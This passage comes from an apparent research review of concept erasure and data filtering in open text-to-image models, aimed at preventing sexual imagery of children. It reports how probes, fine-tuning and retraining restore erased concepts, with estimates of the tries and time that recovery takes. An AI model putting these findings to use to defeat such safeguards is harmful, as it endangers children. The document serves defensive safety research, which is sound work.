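Developers of stronger methods can reply that many of these failures occurred with early erasure methods. Xiang and colleagues compared VisualErase with older methods on seven probes, six of which work through text. For Van Gogh's style, the most successful text-based probe worked 88% of the time against SPM, 64% against RECE, 44% against AdvUnlearn and 4% against STEREO. All seven probes had a 0% success rate against VisualErase. The highest success rate against VisualErase was 8% for an erased celebrity and 0.1% for erased nudity.

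The range is wide enough to show that some edits are more superficial than others. VisualErase also trains the denoiser with an empty prompt, so it acts on the ability that a text-free probe tests. This could make the comparison flatter VisualErase, because a defence usually does well against the kind of test that motivated it. Xiang and colleagues developed both VisualErase and the text-free probe. None of the seven probes changes the model's weights.

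Thorough erasure has tended to reduce a model's ability to draw unrelated concepts. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the unedited model scored 78% on the ten objects. UCE and RECE, which were easy to probe, still drew unrelated concepts almost as well, scoring 75.0% and 71.7%. STEREO and gradient ascent, which resisted the input search, scored 52.8% and 52.2%, about a third lower than the unedited model. Lu and colleagues had already kept the gradient-ascent training short to limit this damage.

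Explicit content shows a similar pattern. Moon (2025) reports two measures from *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, a test suite that covers 33 concepts: the share of images that still showed the target and the selectivity of each edit. With the unedited model, 65% of images showed the target and selectivity was 0.59. UCE barely changed either measure, with 60% and 0.55. ESD and MACE reduced the share to 34%, but their selectivity fell to 0.13.

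The trade-off varies by method. Receler reduced the share to 27%, further than ESD or MACE did, and kept a selectivity of 0.31. SLD did well on both measures (34% and 0.53), but it intervenes only during generation, so users of an open model can leave it out.

VisualErase seems to avoid most of the damage to unrelated concepts, judging by the FID and CLIP scores that Xiang and colleagues report. But these measures can hide large losses. STEREO's FID in the same comparison suggested only a modest decline, whereas Lu and colleagues found that a model treated with STEREO lost about a third of its accuracy on unrelated concepts. Some of this difference may arise because each group ran its own version of STEREO. Whether VisualErase does as little damage as its scores suggest will remain uncertain until someone tests it on individual concepts in the same way.

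Of the methods Lu and colleagues studied, gradient ascent had the strongest case for having removed the concept from the model. It reduced the model's ability to draw other things by a third, a loss a developer might accept in return for reliable protection. The erased object still appeared in 6.5% of pictures under one probe.

### From single concepts to the combination

None of these studies probed a combination of two concepts. Applying their findings to explicit imagery of children requires several further inferences, some better supported than others.

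If a developer erases sexual content but not children, and the edit only makes the model avoid sexual content, then a user who gets past the edit again has a model with both concepts. SAE-Audit recovered nudity from all five edited models it could test, which supports the premise that edits only make models avoid the content, subject to the caveat about supplied information. But the results for VisualErase show that at least one edit resists several other probes for nudity. Nudity is also not the same as sexual conduct, and Lu and colleagues say their work on objects and styles does not cover actions, relationships or abstract ideas.

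The next step in the argument is that the model can still combine a recovered concept with other content. Human raters saw a recognisable cat in the prompted scene in half of the pictures made with the real signal. This evidence is limited, because the sample was tiny and placing a cat in a scene is a simple composition. Other pictures showed fur without a cat, so a concept can also come back in a form too broken to combine with anything.

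Even a low recovery rate may be enough. In the earlier example, a model draws the dog 90% of the time and puts the hat on it 80% of the time when it can draw both. If an edit has erased hats and a user can bring them back at rate q, the chance of a dog in a hat is 0.72 × q. With the input-search rates from Lu and colleagues, and five seconds for each try, the time needed for a 95% chance of success is:

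| Method used to erase hats | Recovery rate (q) | Chance of a dog in a hat | Tries needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 51% | 5 | 25 seconds |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 4.5% | 65 | 5 minutes |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.4% | 692 | 58 minutes |

The times leave out the search, and the calculation uses average rates for other objects. The last row is the least reliable because gradient ascent also scored 0.6% with ordinary prompts, so the classifier may have mislabeled those few pictures. The damaged model would probably also draw dogs less well. Still, a hundredfold difference between methods changes the time from seconds to an hour, while the standard for open weights requires years.

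Erasing the concept of children instead might not be safer. "Child" is an object category, like "cat" or "truck", and objects were among the easiest concepts for SAE-Audit to recover. The comparison is loose, because "child" covers far more variety than "fire hydrant", which could make it easier or harder to recover.

An edit that blocks only the combination may not fit the removal account, which assumes that the model has learned the concept and can lose it. A model that can combine concepts may never have learned the combination as a separate one. Early models could draw a chair in the shape of an avocado on request, even though such pictures were presumably very improbable without a prompt. Making pictures of a combination improbable is therefore not enough to show removal, because the model can build them again from parts that the edit deliberately preserves.

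The published tests of CoGFD do not show whether it breaks the link between the combined concepts or only trains the model not to produce the combination when a prompt describes it in ordinary terms.

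## What further training does to an erased model

Fine-tuning changes the edited weights, unlike probes such as input searches. An illustrator who fine-tunes an open model on her own drawings may bring back a concept the developer erased, even if none of the drawings shows it. Researchers call this resurgence. Deliberately retraining the model on examples of an erased concept can also restore it.

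### How often erased concepts return

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) applied seven erasure methods to an older open model and then trained the edited models further. The methods were ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, SDD, EraseDiff and SHS. SDD trains the model to respond to the concept's name as if the prompt were empty. EraseDiff has a similar aim but uses a different kind of optimisation. SHS, like SalUn, first finds the weights that matter most to the concept and then changes them.

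The researchers set each method four tasks:

- erasing 100 celebrities, which they checked with a program that recognises famous faces
- erasing the film character Iron Man, which they checked by asking a model that reads both images and text
- erasing automobiles, ships and birds together, which they checked with CLIP
- erasing self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, which they checked with a classifier for inappropriate pictures.

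The later training used pictures of the same general kind as the erased concept, but without the concept itself. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for example, the researchers trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. They wanted to know what ordinary updates do, so they did not pick pictures that seemed likely to bring the concept back.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the erased concept appeared before and after the later training.

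| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | not scored |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
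| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff's result for objects is the clearest case of resurgence. The edit had worked almost perfectly, and harmless training undid nearly all of it. In the earlier example of a dog in a hat, each try had a 0.72 × q chance of success, where q is the rate at which the model draws the erased hat. If hats behaved like these objects, a user would need about 2,079 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success before the harmless training, and three after it.

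Other rows are weaker evidence about resurgence, because the method had barely erased the concept. The model edited with SalUn still drew the erased objects 83% of the time, with large differences between runs. UCE's score on unsafe content rose only slightly, but there was little erasure for later training to undo. The researchers had chosen prompts labelled as giving inappropriate pictures at least 70% of the time, and the edited model still gave them 65% of the time. SDD has no score for unsafe content because its edit left the model unable to draw anything properly.

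The figures for Iron Man come from few pictures and vary a lot between runs, so the smaller rises there are weak evidence. Suriyakumar and colleagues also report that erased concepts returned modestly with MACE on all four tasks, although their own figure for objects fell slightly. The main contrast also appeared on a second open model, where recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 29% to 93% with ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE.

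With ESD, resurgence grew sharply as the number of erased concepts increased. The other six methods did not show this pattern.

After further training, models sometimes drew an erased concept when prompted for something else. One model that had lost automobiles but kept airplanes drew an automobile when asked for an airplane. This happened with four methods, including UCE, on less than 1% of prompts for each. A developer who tests only prompts that name the erased concept would miss it.

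### Replications and conflicting results

Other celebrities are only loosely "unrelated" to the erased ones, since they all have faces. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of further training. Some of the new training pictures showed things close to the erased concept and others showed things far from it, and the researchers screened the pictures to keep the concept itself out. The next table gives the percentage of generated pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, before and after this training. The unedited model scored at least 98% on all four concepts.

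| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Pikachu | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 18 → 100 | 0 → 39 | 8 → 44 |
| SalUn | 0 → 46 | not reported | not reported | 15 → 70 |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 28 → 49 | 3 → 24 | not reported |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 2 | 31 → 53 |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 22 | not reported | 0 → 13 |

Concept ablation and SPM had not properly erased golf balls or Van Gogh's style in the first place. The other methods rank in broadly the same order as in Suriyakumar and colleagues' work, with ESD near the bottom and UCE near the top.

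George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's and the classifier recognises the concept in at least 30% of pictures. By that rule, golf balls stayed erased under MACE and dogs stayed erased under Receler, although the classifier still recognised them in 15% and 22% of pictures. The rule is useful for comparing methods but far too lenient for judging a safeguard. At those rates, a user needs only 19 tries for a 95% chance of getting a golf ball, and 13 for a dog.

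Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeated this kind of test on two concepts and four edits. With ESD-u, the golf ball returned almost at once and Van Gogh's style returned later. With ESD-x, the golf ball returned more slowly and the style stayed erased. With Receler, both stayed erased, judged by the same two-part rule.

George and colleagues and Aladawi and colleagues report conflicting results for UCE, even before any further training. After the UCE edit for golf balls, George and colleagues still found them in 1% of pictures, while Aladawi and colleagues found them in 80%. For Van Gogh's style, George and colleagues reported the higher figure, 31% against 11%. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the settings and the format of the text embeddings explain the golf ball result. A developer can't rely on a published UCE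 score to predict how their own copy will behave.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* that leading methods for suppressing unsafe content also lose most of their effect after further training on entirely benign pictures. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) treats the accidental return of erased concepts after simple fine-tuning as a general weakness of unlearning methods.

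The two tables come from older models with U-Net denoisers, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models built on transformers. But resurgence does not seem limited to one design. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. After unlearning, the classifiers still got about 50% of the examples they were meant to forget right. Further training on only the other examples raised that to nearly 100%.

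### Why unrelated training can restore a concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a much simpler model, in which the denoiser is a single matrix W that turns a noisy latent into a noise prediction. An erased concept occupies a set of directions C. If erasure has worked perfectly, W produces nothing in those directions. Later training changes W along a set of directions S, which depend on the new pictures. Unless S and C are at right angles, part of that change falls inside C.

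An example with two numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the erased concept is the direction (1, 0), and the edited model has a strength of 0 in that direction. If training on the new pictures moves the weights by (0.6, 0.8), the concept's strength rises to 0.6, even though nobody was trying to restore it. Moving the weights by (0, 1) would have left it at 0.

The formal result is a lower limit on how strongly training pulls on the erased directions:

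slope within C ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

Here α falls from 1 towards 0 as more noise is mixed into the latent, and γ measures the overlap between S and C. In the example, γ is 0.6², or 0.36. With α = 0.75, the slope within C is at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. This lower limit is highest for very noisy latents, which occur in the early steps of generation.

A small slope can still produce a large change. In this simple model, the error is shaped like a bowl, and the step to the bottom equals the slope divided by the curvature. The curvature is low in directions where the new pictures hardly vary. With a slope of 0.6, a curvature of 2 gives a step of 0.3, while a curvature of 0.5 gives a step of 1.2. An erased concept that is nearly absent from the new pictures may therefore be more sensitive to them.

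Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude from this that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the overlap is not zero, but their formula supports a narrower claim. It defines γ as the smallest overlap of any direction in S, so a single direction with no overlap reduces the lower limit to zero. If the training in the example pushed along both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), γ would be 0 and the formula would not guarantee any resurgence, although the first direction would still restore the concept. Varied training data probably contain many directions with no overlap. The general idea is still plausible and fits most of the experiments, but the proof covers only some cases of a linear model, and the researchers leave open whether it extends to real networks.

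If the idea is right, further training may weaken the erasure of sexual content. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model with nudity erased still knows related harmless concepts, such as skin, which make nudity easier to relearn. Ordinary pictures of people share skin, bodies and poses with explicit ones, so later training on them probably overlaps with the erased concept, although the size of the overlap has not been measured.

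The linear model cannot represent an edit that blocks a combination of concepts but keeps each concept on its own. If a matrix leaves (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "hat" unchanged, it must also leave their sum, (1, 1), unchanged. An edit such as CoGFD therefore has to rely on the network's nonlinear parts, and none of these experiments measured how stable such an edit is.

### Why UCE resists resurgence

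UCE suggests that resurgence is an imperfect measure of how thoroughly a concept has been erased. It showed little resurgence in most of these tests, yet Lu and colleagues recovered concepts from it with an input search more often than from any other method they probed.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE is stable because it maps the erased name directly to a broader concept, for example by turning a particular celebrity into "a person". MACE, by contrast, mainly changes the surrounding words and then adds its own fine-tuning. They also tested whether UCE's stability depended on which layers the later training changed. Even when they trained only the cross-attention layers, which UCE had rewritten, the model produced the erased celebrities in no more than 0.4% of pictures.

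The choice of which layers to edit probably affects how well erasure survives further training. In tests by Aladawi and colleagues, erasure lasted longer with ESD-x, which edits the cross-attention layers, than with ESD-u. They note that ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights as ESD-u. But the choice of layers can't be the whole explanation, since ESD also edited the cross-attention layers in the main celebrity test and almost all of the erasure was lost.

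Another likely reason UCE passes the resurgence test is that later training on captions about other people does little to change what the erased name maps to. The redirection would then survive, and so would the model's underlying ability to generate the concept. Passing the test is useful to a developer worried about accidental resurgence, but it is not evidence that the concept has left the model.

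Siddiqui and colleagues found a different pattern in their classifiers. The unlearning methods that best resisted further training moved the weights furthest from the original model, and the researchers designed new methods to increase that distance. UCE changes only a small part of the network, so it does not obviously fit this pattern. Distance may matter more for methods that retrain much of the network, or classifiers may differ from image generators in this respect.

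### Erasure designed to survive later training

Developers of newer methods accept that ordinary edits are fragile and try to prepare the model for what users will do to it. Gao and colleagues do this by rehearsing the attack. Their method, meta-unlearning, can be added to ESD, SDD, UCE or RECE, and it repeats the following steps:

1. Take a copy of the edited model and train it briefly on examples of the erased concept, as someone trying to restore the concept would.
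2. Measure how well the copy has relearned the concept, and how much worse it has become at related harmless concepts.
3. Change the weights of the edited model so that the next copy will relearn less and lose more.

The second and third steps use the loss

loss = −E_erased(copy) − ζ × [E_harmless(copy) − E_harmless(model)]

where E is the error in predicting noise for each kind of picture, and ζ sets the weight of the second term. The loss is low when the copy still draws the erased concept badly and has become worse at the harmless ones. The idea is that a person who retrains the model on nudity would lose its ability to draw skin, and would end up with a model that is of little use for either.

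This depends on the slopes of the two errors. Suppose the slope is (1, 0) for the erased concept and (0.5, 0.3) for a harmless one. Training on the erased concept with a step size of 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.1, 0). The error on the erased concept falls by 0.1 and the error on the harmless one by 0.05, so relearning the erased concept also improves the harmless one. Meta-unlearning tries to shrink the erased concept's slope and turn the harmless concept's slope around. If the harmless slope becomes (−0.5, 0.3), the same step raises the harmless error by 0.05.

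The calculation applies only to small steps. Gao and colleagues say they aim to slow relearning, and their objective does not limit what a model can learn from long training.

The researchers tested the method on two open models, using pictures from a third model for the later training. Some sets of pictures came from harmful prompts, one came only from benign prompts, and others covered copyrighted characters and artists' styles. Using a third model's pictures is a modest check that the defence was not merely fitted to the data used to develop it. Most of the tests still used the kind of training the method simulates, in which someone supplies examples of the erased concept.

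Aladawi and colleagues object that such a model cannot distinguish malicious users from legitimate ones, so the damage to harmless concepts could also affect people with good reasons to adapt it. They also object that the method takes about two hours on expensive hardware, compared with six minutes for their own. When they compared the two methods, which one worked better depended on the concept.

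Their method, projected gradient unlearning (PGU), starts from the overlap explanation and adds a hardening step to a model that someone has already edited:

1. Choose harmless concepts that look like the erased one.
2. Record the denoiser's activations for those concepts, and find the main directions in them.
3. Train the edited model a little more, and remove from every change the part that lies along those directions.

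If a training step would change the weights by (0.6, 0.8) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the method applies only (0, 0.8). This extra training continues the erasure in ESD models, while in UCE and Receler models it is ordinary training on the harmless concepts.

The paper claims that hardening ensures later fine-tuning "cannot undo" the erasure, but the algorithm does not ensure this. It removes the protected directions from the developer's own training, and a later user who fine-tunes the released weights has no reason to do the same. The mathematics guarantees only that hardening leaves the model's response to the similar-looking concepts unchanged.

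Hardening is better described as delaying the erased concept's return. Aladawi and colleagues checked each model at points numbered 0 to 9 during the later training. Hardening moved the return of the golf ball in the ESD-u model from point 1 to point 4. It made no difference in the ESD-x model, where the golf ball came back at point 4 whatever settings they tried. It also did nothing for the UCE model that had never lost the golf ball, and they advise developers to check that the original erasure worked before hardening.

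Their best result is for Van Gogh's style in the ESD-u model. The classifier's score peaked at 71.4% without hardening and 28.6% with it, just below the 30% at which they count a concept as revived. They call this complete protection, but a user prompting such a model would need only nine tries for a 95% chance of getting a picture in the style. The style still crossed the threshold at two of the four strengths they tried, and they chose the best strength using the same test that they report.

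One of their comparisons is useful beyond this method. They tried to keep golf balls from returning by using two sets of harmless concepts. One set was other sports balls, such as tennis balls and basketballs, and the other was things that look like golf balls, such as pearls, marbles and eggs. The lookalikes delayed the return until point 4, and the sports balls only until point 2. This supports the view that an erased concept comes back through shared visual features more than through shared meaning. That is again discouraging for explicit content, because the harmless images that look most like it are ordinary pictures of people.

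After finding that erasure is fragile under later training, Li and colleagues designed ResAlign, a framework for erasing unsafe content that is meant to be more resilient. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that relearning can reverse leading methods based on fine-tuning, and introduces Diffusion Model Unlearning by Memorization. It reports that this method resists the same relearning attack better and preserves more of the model's other abilities. This is a first test by the method's own developers and does not establish that the erasure is irreversible, because someone who wants the concept back could use a different attack.

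### Accidental return and deliberate retraining

These defences address two different threats, and success against one is weak evidence about the other.

In accidental resurgence, the new training pictures contain no examples of the erased concept, so whatever comes back must have come from information still in the weights. An edit that removed all of that information could in principle prevent this. A developer can also reduce the risk without removing the information, by placing the edit where ordinary training seldom changes it, which may be what UCE does.

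Someone who supplies new examples of the concept also supplies the missing information, so even a model that had never learned the concept could learn it from them. In the two-number example, training now pushes along (1, 0) itself instead of (0.6, 0.8), which only partly overlaps with it, so the defense can no longer rely on a right angle between the two directions. Resisting this kind of training means making the concept hard to learn at all while leaving the model easy to train on everything else. That is much harder, especially when the forbidden concept shares most of its features with permitted ones.

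The published tests differ in whether the later training included the erased concept. PGU was tested only against training that left it out, so its success with Van Gogh's style doesn't show whether the erasure would survive fine-tuning on Van Gogh's paintings. Meta-unlearning was tested against training that included examples of the concept, and its stated aim was to slow relearning.

Both threats matter for child safety. Accidental return affects people with no bad intentions, who may fine-tune a model that its developer described as safe, publish the result, and never learn that the safeguard is gone. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether responsibility would then lie with the developer whose edit did not last or the user who unknowingly undid it, but leave the question open.

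Deliberate retraining is the harder threat, and it is also harder to prepare for because meta-unlearning needs examples of what it defends against. A developer could train the defence on adult sexual content, but a defence aimed at the combination itself would need proxies for both training and testing.

These defences are still far from the 20 years that Creţu and colleagues gave as an example of an adequate delay. PGU's best delay for an object was from point 1 to point 4, or roughly fourfold. Even if a defence slowed deliberate retraining by the same factor, which nobody has shown, adapting a model would take at most four hours instead of the hour or less it takes now. Extending that hour to 20 years would require slowing retraining by a factor of about 175,000.

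## Keeping a concept out of the training data

Every erasure method starts from a model that has already learned the concept, so probes and later training may uncover whatever the edit leaves behind. Concept filtering removes pictures of the concept before training. If the filter catches all of them, the model never learns the concept.

Perfect filtering therefore shows roughly the most that erasure could achieve, since removing everything a model knows about a concept would leave it much like a model that never saw the concept. If users can easily teach the concept to a model that never saw it, they can probably also teach it to a model after perfect erasure.

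Creţu and colleagues define filtering as training on D without D_c, where D is the full set of captioned pictures and D_c is the subset that shows the concept c. A developer has to choose and define the concept, find the pictures that show it, and decide which parts of the model to train from scratch. If the developer reuses an existing text encoder, a model trained without pictures of dogs may still receive a detailed embedding for the word "dog".

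### The recommendation and two earlier models

In their guidelines, Thorn and All Tech Is Human ask developers of open models to make their "best efforts" to keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. Developers can do this by removing either kind of picture. The two organizations set a stricter rule for models built to make people look younger, whose training data should contain no adult sexual content. They rate the expected impact of separating the two kinds of picture as "significant", but warn that cleaning a dataset too thoroughly can reduce a model's other abilities.

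Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the guidelines, according to Creţu and colleagues, who found no earlier assessment of whether removing children from the training data would work. The guidelines cite Okawa and colleagues' experiments on coloured shapes to support the advice, but those experiments did not test whether filtering real photographs stops a model from combining concepts.

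Creţu and colleagues briefly describe two earlier models that give some idea of what filtering can do. One is GLIDE, an early text-to-image model. Nichol and colleagues removed pictures of people from its training data to prevent harmful images of people, and afterwards they could not prompt it to produce any picture of a person, harmful or harmless. Filtering out people may therefore be enough to stop misuse through prompts, but the resulting model is far less general than any current commercial or open one.

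The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 applied a narrower filter. Their dataset included a score for how likely each picture was to be explicit, and they left out the pictures with high scores. Other researchers later showed that the models could still generate sexually explicit content. The filter may have missed some explicit pictures, or the models may have learned enough from the pictures below the cut-off to generate such content. Creţu and colleagues say such failures are hard to understand because the developers of these early filters did not formally define what they were trying to remove.

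### Finding the pictures to remove

Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children instead of images of sexually explicit conduct because "a person under 18" is narrower and less ambiguous. They counted paintings, digital art and pictures of only part of a body as images of children, as well as photographs, since a model could learn what children look like from any of these.

Labelling billions of pictures by hand would be too expensive, so the researchers compared more than 20 automated detectors. Some searched the caption for words such as "toddler" or gave it to a language model. Others estimated the age of each face, or used a model that understands pictures to check whether a child was present. The researchers tested the detectors on samples from two datasets that people had already labelled. CC3M is a general collection of web pictures with carefully cleaned captions, and the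 sample came from its pictures of people. LAION-Face contains web pictures of faces, with much less tidy captions.

The table shows the detector that found the most children in each category.

| Information used | CC3M: children found | CC3M: other pictures wrongly flagged | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
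| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best CC3M detector flagged a picture if either of two tests did. The first test gave the picture and its caption to a model that answers questions about images. On its own, it found 89.8% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 13.0% of the other pictures. The second test searched the caption for any of 556 terms, even inside longer words, so "brat" matched "celebration". Adding this search caught about four more of every hundred pictures of children, but raised the share of other pictures wrongly flagged to 35%.

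The CC3M sample had 1,675 pictures with a child and 8,262 without. At these rates, the detector flags about 1,570 pictures correctly and 2,890 wrongly, so nearly two thirds of the pictures it removes show no child. It also misses about 100 of the pictures with a child. If 7% of a two-billion-picture dataset showed children, the same miss rate would leave about 8.5 million pictures of children in the training data.

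Finding the images of children in a large dataset is slow and expensive, which limits how well developers can filter it. Labelling billions of pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the detector. Running many processors at once shortens the wait but costs more, and some commercial services limit how quickly customers can send requests. The best detector for LAION-Face was too slow and expensive even for this study, so the researchers used the CC3M detector on both datasets, although it found only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face.

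Filtering removed about 27% of each dataset. The researchers estimated that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M, roughly 0.6% of the pictures left, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, roughly 2%. Okawa and colleagues had suggested that a filter might not need to catch everything, as long as the number remaining fell below some threshold. The next experiment tested whether these numbers were low enough.

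### What the filtered models could still produce

Creţu and colleagues trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. They gave each pair of models the same starting weights, picture order and random noise, so that any difference between the two would come from the filtering. They then tried to generate their proxy, a child wearing glasses.

More than 1,100 people recruited online judged 12 pictures each. At least three people rated each picture on a seven-point scale from "very confident" that it did not show a child wearing glasses to "very confident" that it did. The researchers counted a rating as a success if the person was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. They also asked how old the child looked and whether the picture resembled a photograph, a doll or a piece of art.

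The researchers tested the filtered models with prompts they wrote, with prompts that a program improved, and with their own prompts after fine-tuning the models on pictures of children. The table gives the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of success and how much older the children looked than those from the unfiltered model.

| Test of the filtered model | CC3M: tries | LAION-Face: tries | CC3M: years older | LAION-Face: years older |
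|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' prompts | 12 | 9 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then researchers' prompts | one more than unfiltered | same as unfiltered | 2.6 | 3.3 |

Filtering did make the proxy harder to generate. With the researchers' prompts, raters' confidence was more than two points lower on the seven-point scale than for the unfiltered models. But needing 12 tries means each try succeeds between 22% and 24% of the time. At five seconds a try, as in the earlier examples, 12 tries take one minute. The detector evidently missed enough pictures of children for the model to learn the concept and combine it with glasses.

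The clearest effect of filtering was on age. Children in images from the unfiltered models looked between seven and eight on average, while those from the filtered models looked about 15 with the researchers' prompts. A likely reason is that detectors most often miss teenagers who look almost adult, although the study did not test this. The shift matters somewhat in practice because some American states impose heavier penalties for material showing younger children, but the legal problem remains because a 15-year-old is still under 18.

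Fine-tuning removed most of the limited protection that filtering had provided. Raters were still slightly less confident about pictures from the fine-tuned models than about pictures from the unfiltered models, but the number of tries needed was almost the same. The fine-tuning pictures were chosen because they showed children, without regard to glasses. The model had already learned about glasses from its original training data, so restoring the concept of children was enough to restore the combination.

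Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted the models to the appearance of a particular child. Raters were about equally confident that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses, and that they showed the right child, whether or not the model's training data had been filtered. This part of the study used only three children and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a modest protective effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

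Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. For closed models, filtering could still be useful alongside prompt filters and account suspensions, which the study did not test. For open models, a single round of fine-tuning leaves a difference of only a few years in apparent age, and users can train the model further.

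The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers trained them on far fewer pictures. They argue that this makes filtering look better than it would in practice, because more pictures of children remain in larger datasets after filtering and larger models combine concepts more easily. The fall from 12 tries on CC3M to 9 on LAION-Face supports this argument only weakly, because LAION-Face also concentrates on faces, has different captions and kept a larger share of its pictures of children. A company that could afford better detection or manual checking might get better results than the study did.

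The number 12 also applies only to the proxy, and the real combination could take more tries. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is more informative than the number, although it too might come out differently for another concept.

### Damage to related concepts

Filtering out children also removes whatever appears in the same pictures. Creţu and colleagues first looked for damage with CMMD, a measure that, like FID, compares a group of generated pictures with real ones. In most cases, CMMD did not change significantly. To check individual concepts, they also used every model to generate 50 pictures each of "playground", "mother" and "woman", which often appear with children.

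The filtered LAION-Face model became much worse at drawing playgrounds, and raters' confidence that a picture showed one fell by 2.3 points. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant loss. The researchers suggest this is because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so the filter probably left enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

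The effects on "mother" were less predictable. Filtering made it easier for the CC3M model to draw a woman for this word, perhaps because fewer children in the training pictures complicated the concept. But the women looked older, by about 12 years with CC3M and 9 with LAION-Face. The LAION-Face model was also more likely to draw mothers as paintings or other artwork. For "woman", neither model had more difficulty, and apparent age did not change significantly. The only clear difference was that the LAION-Face model produced more artwork.

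Some of this damage could have come from the detectors' many false alarms. To check, the researchers filtered each dataset again, using detectors that wrongly flagged fewer pictures but missed slightly more children, and trained a new model on each. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer appeared more often as artwork, but playgrounds were still harder to generate. With CC3M, the more selective filter caused new problems, including fewer recognisable playgrounds and more mothers drawn as artwork. Better detection can therefore reduce some side effects, but it doesn't solve the problem that children and playgrounds appear in the same pictures.

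A larger dataset would probably solve part of the problem, because it would still contain many pictures of playgrounds after filtering. But Creţu and colleagues expect changes in how people look to persist at any scale. If a filter removes most pictures of young mothers and few of older ones, the remaining pictures misrepresent mothers. Creţu and colleagues also noticed more women with head coverings in the filtered models' pictures of mothers, but they did not measure this systematically. The damage resembles the harm that erasure does to neighbouring concepts, but a developer who filters discovers it only after training the whole model.

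### A concept the model had never seen

Imperfect detectors could explain these results, so Creţu and colleagues looked for a case in which filtering was perfect. They took an existing open model and tested it on Sprigatito, a Pokémon cat released in November 2022, which did not exist when the model was trained. The training data could not have contained the character, so the model was like one trained on data from which a perfect filter had removed it.

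The researchers prompted the model with Sprigatito's name and with 20 descriptions of its appearance, generating five pictures from each description. None of the pictures showed the character. By the usual rule of thumb, 100 failures in a row rule out a success rate above about 3% for that set of descriptions. Leaving the concept out of the training data therefore appeared to protect against users who can only write prompts.

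After the model was then fine-tuned on the character, it could draw the character wearing glasses. One of the researchers judged that 87 of 100 pictures showed this combination. At that rate, a user needs two tries for at least a 95% chance of success.

The character's name might have helped, because it contains *gatito*, Spanish for "small cat", and the model had already learned about cats. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled into a meaningless word. At first, the model learned the character and could place it in a forest, but could not reliably add glasses. After more fine-tuning, it produced the combination in 85 of 100 pictures, almost as often as with the real name. A familiar word therefore made composition easier but was not necessary.

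This result limits what even perfect erasure could achieve in an open model. Suppose an edit removed hats so completely that no probe could find them and unrelated training never brought them back. The edited model would then be much like the model that had never seen Sprigatito. A user with pictures of hats could teach it the concept again, and it could soon draw hats on the dogs it already knew. Perfect removal would still fail the time-based standard for open weights if this teaching took only a short time.

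Retraining a model on examples of an erased concept is a good test of whether the safeguard holds. It doesn't reliably show whether the concept was still present after erasure, because the model can learn it afresh from the examples.

Thorough erasure could still resist deliberate retraining better than superficial erasure, because learning a concept from nothing might take more examples or time than recovering one that the edit only suppressed. Creţu and colleagues did not compare the two. Perfect filtering is an upper limit only for methods that remove information. A model hardened with meta-unlearning could in principle resist retraining better than one that had never seen the concept.

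Sprigatito is also an easy concept to learn. It has one fixed design and resembles the cats and cartoons that the model already knew, whereas children and sexual conduct vary enormously in appearance. A model that had never seen a child might take much longer to learn the concept, though pictures of adults would already have taught it about faces, bodies and clothes. None of these experiments shows how quickly a model could learn a broad concept from nothing, because the CC3M and LAION-Face experiments used an imperfect filter and the Sprigatito experiment, though its filter was perfect, tested a narrow concept.

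### Why filtering works better for some language models

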